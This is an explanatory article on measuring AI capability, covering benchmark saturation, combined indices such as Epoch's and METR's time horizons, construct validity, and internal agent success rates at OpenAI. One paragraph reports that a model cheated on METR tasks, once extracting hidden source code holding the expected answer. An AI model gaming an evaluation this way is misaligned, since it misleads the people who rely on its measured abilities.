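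MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, has harder questions than MMLU and ten options instead of four, which reduced the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 10%. GPT-4o scored about 73% on it, 16 points lower than on MMLU. GPQA Diamond, released in November 2023, became the usual test of scientific knowledge as MMLU scores levelled off.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was a direct response to scores above 90% on MMLU. In the first results, from January 2025, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The organisers had used some models to filter the questions, which may have put those models at a disadvantage, so Artificial Analysis discourages comparing them directly with later models. Scores rose quickly, and Lee reports a score of 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 in April 2026.

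| Benchmark | Published | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | about 73% (GPT-4o) | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5, August 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 64.7% with tools (Claude Opus 5, August 2026) |

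In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Top scores on HLE were still well below 100%, but some of its answer keys were wrong, so it was unclear how much higher a better model could score. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

The index's version history shows how quickly it now replaces tests. It dropped MATH-500 in August 2025, and MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and a 2025 mathematics contest in January 2026. In June it dropped IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, because, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September. It added Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a test of banking support in June and removed both by the end of September. Of the ten tests in January's version, none remained in its original form in October. Saturation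 wasn't always the stated reason, since some of the replacements were also more realistic or had fewer faults.

Each change to the index makes scores harder to compare over time. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when the index changed in January 2026, although no model had become worse. The new tests left room for higher scores but barely separated the three leading models, which scored 50, 49 and 48. Artificial Analysis delayed further changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out, but decided in September that it could not wait for the next full version to make them.

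### Has the model mastered the task, or is the test used up?

When five models all score between 98% and 99% on MATH-500, they may have mastered this level of mathematics, the test may have too few hard questions to separate them, or both. A saturated test is a poor guide to which model is better, but its high scores may still be good evidence that all the models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral in itself, and as a problem only when it doesn't reflect real mastery.

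If the remaining mistakes disappear when someone corrects the answer key, the models have probably mastered what the test asks. On most of the older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, most of the mistakes disappeared, but some remained. A tester can also try harder questions on the same subject. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU but 16 points lower on MMLU-Pro, so its MMLU score did not mean it had mastered academic knowledge. In mathematics, the same check supports the high scores on MATH-500, because leading models now solve about half of the main FrontierMath problems, which are far harder than anything in MATH-500.

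A stricter test requires a model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, so the test looks saturated. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

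Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, so the stricter rule magnifies an existing small failure rate. But the failure rate is what matters to a company that plans to run the same task thousands of times without supervision, because a 4% rate produces twice as many errors as a 2% rate. Because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the results are weaker evidence that models haven't mastered simple text tasks.

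These checks suggest that models have mastered the problems in MATH-500, and that MMLU has little room left to measure improvement. With simple visual questions, high scores hide a real weakness. The distinction matters most when people rely on a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a saturated test can no longer do that.

Saturated tests still have some uses. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond and IFBench on new models, and these tests can separate smaller or cheaper models. A system builder can also use an easy test as a minimum requirement. If a model that used to score 94% scores 80% after an update, something has probably broken.

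### What a replacement costs

Writing questions that the best models can't answer takes people who know more than the models do, and there are fewer such people each year. Humanity's Last Exam drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Scale Labs lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes total $500,000, or $200 for each of the benchmark's 2,500 questions, before the cost of reviewing them.

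Realistic tasks take more work to create than exam questions. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that they needed 14 specialised partners to produce 206 tasks for GDPx, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while nobody has an equally clear method for creating meaningful tests for frontier models.

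Human baselines, which show how well or how quickly people do the same tasks, add to the cost. METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take people, pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, having three people attempt each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

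An easier option is to remove the questions that every model gets right. The index now uses 40 of the 70 problems in the CritPt physics benchmark, after Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. In January 2026 the best model had solved only 11.6% of the original set. Pruning spreads the scores out, but it hardly helps to tell models apart. If two models both solve the 30 easy problems, and one solves 24 of the other 40 while the other solves 20, the gap between them is 5.7 points on the full set and 10 points on the reduced set. Both gaps come from the same four problems, and the standard error grows along with the gap.

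Hard questions are expensive to produce, so the benchmarks that replace saturated ones tend to be small. A score of 60% on 40 problems can have a standard error of nearly 8 points, even when the model attempts each problem several times. MMLU, by contrast, could measure differences of less than a point until its questions became too easy.

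## Combining benchmarks into one measure of capability

Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones makes it difficult to compare models from different years. A model from 2023 may have a score on MMLU but none on FrontierMath, while the reverse is often true of a model from 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations.

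Averaging whatever scores are available would be unfair, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks would score higher than a better model tested only on hard ones. Artificial Analysis avoids this by running every model on the same nine tests, but its scale changes whenever it replaces a test. Researchers have tried other ways to combine scores into a single number, which differ mainly in how they set each test's weight.

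### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. The scores first need a common scale, because a ten-point lead may be ordinary on one benchmark and enormous on another. Standardising a score means subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a score of 75% becomes 1.5. With z₁ to zₖ for a model's standardised scores on k benchmarks,

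component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Principal component analysis chooses the weights w, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the first principal component varies as much as possible. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Suppose there are two benchmarks and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. They get equal weights, and the first component captures 90% of the variation. The other 10% is in the difference between the two scores, which shows whether a model is unusually good at one of the tests. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

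(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A large first component therefore means little more than that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto brought this method to language models in 2024. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they used it to reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers per model. They then put those numbers into scaling laws, which are formulas that normally predict performance from a model's size, and predicted how models would do on new tasks. These included agent tasks, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

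The basic form of the method needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Zhu started with 548 configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks he studied. The result also depends on which models are in the sample, because adding stronger models raises the averages and lowers the other models' standardised scores. Finally, a weighted sum treats a rise from 50% to 55% the same as one from 94% to 99%, although the second, close to the maximum score, may require a much better model.

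### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory was developed for exams. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues apply a similar method to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the curve is steep.

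On a benchmark with slope a = 1.5 and difficulty D = 1, a model with capability C = 2 scores 82% and a model with C = 1 scores 50%, a gap of 32 points. With the same slope, the two models score 99.8% and 98.9% on an easy benchmark (D = −2), and 1.1% and 0.2% on a very hard one (D = 5). A benchmark therefore gives good information only about models whose capability is close to its difficulty, and it saturates when models move too far past that level.

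The formula can also link models that have never taken the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1.5 and an old model scores 50% on test X. If X has difficulty 0, the old model's ability is also 0. A later model scores 82% on X, so its ability is 1, and 18% on a harder test Z, so Z has difficulty 2. A new model that has taken only Z scores 82% on it, so its ability is 3. The formula then predicts that the old model would score about 5% on Z and the new one about 99% on X, although neither score has been measured. The comparison depends on the later model, the only one that took both tests. If contamination inflated its score on X, the estimated gap between the old and new models will be wrong too.

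With real data, a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide few links. They also had to choose a zero point, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1.

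On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch's public index uses a different scale with larger numbers. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

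The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. When no model does well on a new benchmark, the data can't show how much better a model would have to be to do well, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. ARC-AGI-3 showed that a difference in scaffold can matter more than the difference between two models.

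People use these indices to judge whether progress is speeding up, which makes sense only if a one-point gain means about the same at every level. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, a capability index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought, without decisive evidence, that AI had probably driven much of the gain. The size of the acceleration depends partly on the index's formula, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

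### METR's time horizon

Readers can't tell from a score of 166 what a model can do. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the time people take to complete its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable measurements, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. The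 people it hires are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and H is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = σ(b(log H − log t))

When t equals H, the model's chance of success is 50%. The formula is the same kind as Epoch's, with log H as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. Epoch works out difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people take to complete the task.

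The number b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. On such a curve, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies widely between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand-hour task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand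 separate one-hour problems would not count as one.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Some time-horizon estimates rose and others fell.

| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
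|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

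Within weeks, the new suite was almost too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, a gap equal to almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

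Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. One person has to hold an hour of debugging in mind, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. If a model could do the parts and manage the handovers, it might complete projects far longer than its measured horizon. She expects this to work for some software projects but not all, because people on a project usually need a shared sense of the whole.

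#### How far to trust the horizon and its trend

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early progress on METR's chart may have come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

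The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adds this uncertainty to METR's analysis and finds that the intervals widen by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. This is expected if the errors affect all tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that grew with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

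Cheating by models is harder to correct for. METR (2026) started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than it had seen in any public model on the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but if they were all counted as failures, the result might leave out tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

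#### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new results and adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the old suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This roughly agrees with the earlier estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. Seven months of growth at that rate would give about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, but the interval around the 12 hours was wide.

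Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

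Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and the suite has few judgement tasks, so it can't yet show how fast models are improving at work that requires judgement. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks whose results someone can check. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work assigned by its own staff than on METR's original tasks.

### Is one number enough?

All three methods can produce a single ranking of models. How much that ranking means depends on how far one general ability explains the scores. Psychologists have long asked the same question about people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common element the general factor.

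Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Every pair of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation. In a standard statistical check, only one factor explained more of the variation than it would in random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies used data from Artificial Analysis, so they aren't fully independent, but Zhu cites similar work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

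The two measures also agree, although they are built in different ways. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates, which use no human times, explained 85% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. Converting their estimate for GPT-5 into a horizon gives about three hours, which is between METR's two estimates. This agreement is encouraging, but both measures rise with time, and any two measures that do so will be correlated.

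The same problem affects the general factor. If children aged five to fifteen took tests in spelling, arithmetic and long jump, their results would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. This would not show that spelling and jumping use the same ability. For AI models, size and release date could have the same effect as age. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. In his data, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests had in common. According to Zhu's summary, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

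Kearns instead proposes a structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, which produce its scores with some measurement error. On results from a leaderboard of open models, it fitted better than a statistical model that ignored size, and it predicted scores on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it better than scaling laws did. But size is rarely known for leading commercial models, so Zhu adjusted for release date. This lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%.

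The correlation of 0.48 and the share of 60% are still substantial, so neither size nor date fully accounts for the general factor. A newer model may also do better at everything because its developers have improved some general ability, in which case adjusting for date removes real progress along with coincidental correlation.

Zhu then tested whether three factors predict benchmark scores better than one. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On the four benchmarks closest to paid work, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and one factor predicted better when he used a different family of prediction methods. Using a single factor seems to lose some information, but not much for predicting these scores.

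It is much less clear what the separate abilities are. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 44 benchmarks, and Zhu points out that the count depends on the statistical rule as well as the data. Zhu's four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. Results also depend on which tests are included. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component captured 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five didn't include MMLU-Pro, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with the coding test HumanEval. That correlation is uncertain with so few models, but adding MMLU-Pro would probably have lowered the 90%.

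Creativity may be one of the separate abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a common factor that remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creative performance therefore depends on more than fluid reasoning, but it could still be linked to general ability, which includes more than fluid reasoning.

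Developers' priorities can also make models better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model, but used one to see how well the simplest method worked.

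Strengths and weaknesses specific to one benchmark matter little when comparing generations of models, but a lot when comparing close rivals. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in scores on each benchmark, and these specific strengths and weaknesses account for the rest. If both follow a bell curve, a model that is two standard deviations ahead of another in general ability will score higher on a given benchmark more than 99% of the time. With a lead of 0.2 standard deviations, it will score higher only about 61% of the time.

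The leading models often have close overall scores. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index. When Jaeho Lee calculated separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall index alone would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

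## Whether scores reflect the named ability and predict real work

A model's score in software engineering is its score on a few tests labelled "software engineering". A company that relies on that score to choose a model to maintain its payroll program has to assume that the tests measure software engineering ability, and that this ability carries over to its own code. Researchers have checked the first assumption mostly by reading benchmark papers closely. They check the second by comparing scores with records of real work, which are much scarcer.

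### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark names. The idea comes from psychology, where testers can't observe a person's character directly and have to justify treating questionnaire answers as a measure of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example. The ability GSM8K names is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match.

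A benchmark has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers basic arithmetic but no geometry or proofs, so it represents school arithmetic well but mathematical reasoning in general rather poorly. Its items also require skills other than reasoning. A model that plans every step of a problem correctly but multiplies two numbers wrongly scores zero on that problem. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason, and Bean and colleagues suggest that models could instead answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 − 5, for the grader to work out.

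The choice of items can also distort a benchmark's content in less obvious ways. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics contest, without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model tested only on AIME problems could score well and still fail on problems with larger numbers.

Convergent validity requires a test's scores to correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. AI benchmarks meet this requirement too easily, because even benchmarks that test quite different things can correlate strongly. The average correlation among the twelve such benchmarks in Zhu's study was 0.79, so a correlation of 0.8 between GSM8K and another mathematics test would be little evidence that GSM8K measures mathematics in particular. A more informative check is whether GSM8K correlates less with tests of other abilities than with other mathematics tests,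 which psychologists call discriminant validity.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast performance outside the test. Suppose an accounting firm runs ten models on GSM8K and then has each check a month's invoices. If the models with higher scores make fewer mistakes, GSM8K has predictive validity for that work. The firm would probably find no such relationship among today's leading models, because their GSM8K scores are all too close to the maximum to predict any differences.

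A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they want its creators to be clearer when moving from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning".

### How well benchmark papers support their claims

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same list of questions about these papers.

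About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition. Using a contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody has settled what "harmlessness" means and a test of it has to use some definition. But readers need to know which definition a paper uses.

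Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about what characters in an invented conversation believe. About 12% took all their items from whatever material was readily available.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers compared the benchmark with similar ones (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

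These percentages are imprecise. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it misses many of the agent benchmarks in current suites, whose tasks are usually closer to real work.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies that criticise benchmarking. They list technical problems including biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination and failure to distinguish signal from noise. They also object that most testing looks at text and happens once, whereas models increasingly handle other media and interact with people and other software. They describe commercial pressures that reward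 record scores and encourage developers to game the results. Because they collected criticisms rather than sampling benchmarks, their review shows which problems researchers have noticed, but not how common those problems are.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

Neither review tests whether scores predict anything. Such a test requires records of real work, and some of the largest belong to AI companies, whose researchers delegate tasks to coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results.

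| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in its September *Research acceleration* report (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks were probably harder to check, and if agents also did worse on them, the true success rate across all delegated work is lower than the reported one. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't match up exactly.

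In another way the measure is strict, because it doesn't count a task as a success if a person intervened. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks finished successfully in the previous six months. Agents therefore contributed to many more finished tasks than they completed alone.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, which overstates the failures because the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished with help.

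These differences make the rise from 23% to 46% hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If 5% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to 43%, the overall rate rises to about 46% without any improvement in the agents.

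The agents could also have improved by more than the figures show, if the tasks within each time band got harder. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents' ability by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March, or by comparing success rates within each kind of work. Its published comparison does neither, and the company warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

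A success rate below one half can still save a lot of time. Let T be the time a person needs for the task, p the agent's chance of success, and c the time the person spends writing the request and checking the result. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, then

expected human time = c + (1 − p)T

Delegating a task to a model saves time on average if checking the result takes less time than the model's success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes. A researcher who can tell at a glance whether an experiment ran properly saves a lot of time, but one who has to read every line of a complicated program may lose time.

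OpenAI's researchers evidently think they gain from using agents. The median researcher's daily agent use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't show how much of a company's work agents do. An agent could succeed at 46% of what researchers delegate and still do only a small share of the work, if they delegated little. Anthropic has a measure that is closer to this share. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that by August its model Claude was leading 26% of this kind of work there, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human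 working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Benchmarks give a much more impressive picture of time horizons than developers' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate. The horizons that benchmarks imply for the corresponding models are 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from similar data in the model card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

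Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's agents would thus be 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. Consistent with this, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and notes that people remain involved even though parts of the work are becoming automated.

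Naam argues that tests with answers a machine can mark right or wrong favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy even in computer science. He doesn't blame the people who make benchmarks for this. He also argues the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

The success rates in the table above allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. I placed each time band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drew the kind of curve METR uses through the two October points. The curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12. METR's own measurements can replace the benchmark side of his comparison. According to Faisal's account of the November results by Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people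 about a working week. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR found for earlier models, Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours.

| Tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | about 8 hours |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, October | about 2¼ hours | 12 to 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | – | about 9 minutes |

The gap at 80% is therefore 30- to 40-fold for OpenAI, which supports Naam's lower ratios. His ratios of 133 and 177 look too high because they depend on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. A model with that horizon would normally have a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times METR's figure.

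#### The objections

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that he should have measured horizons instead of estimating them from the Epoch Capabilities Index. This somewhat weakens the 26.7-hour figure, but the lower ratios still hold without the index.

Another possibility is that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead of the two companies that have. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and 166 on Epoch's index, so if one were dozens of times better than the other at real research, the index would be a very poor guide to that ability.

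The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's hardware, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Benchmark writers try to remove such tasks. The difference matters a great deal when the required success rate is high. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that would make the 80% horizon less than half as long, and 15% impossible tasks would make it a fifth as long. At 20%, the horizon would be zero, however good the model.

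Impossible tasks could therefore explain the whole gap at an 80% success rate if they made up about 19% of what researchers delegate. At a 50% success rate, the same share would shorten the horizon by less than half, but the gap is about 18-fold, so something else must account for most of it.

A likely explanation for the gap is that METR and OpenAI count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can be much slower than insiders. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's two-hour tasks take two hours for someone who knows the code, they might take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. At the upper end, this difference would close the gap at 50%. However, OpenAI's time estimates may not assume an insider, and METR's comparison involved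 very few tasks.

The claim about slow growth also depends on the success rate chosen. Curves through the March and October figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. But two time bands are a weak basis for estimating a horizon this far below two hours. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the October 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16.

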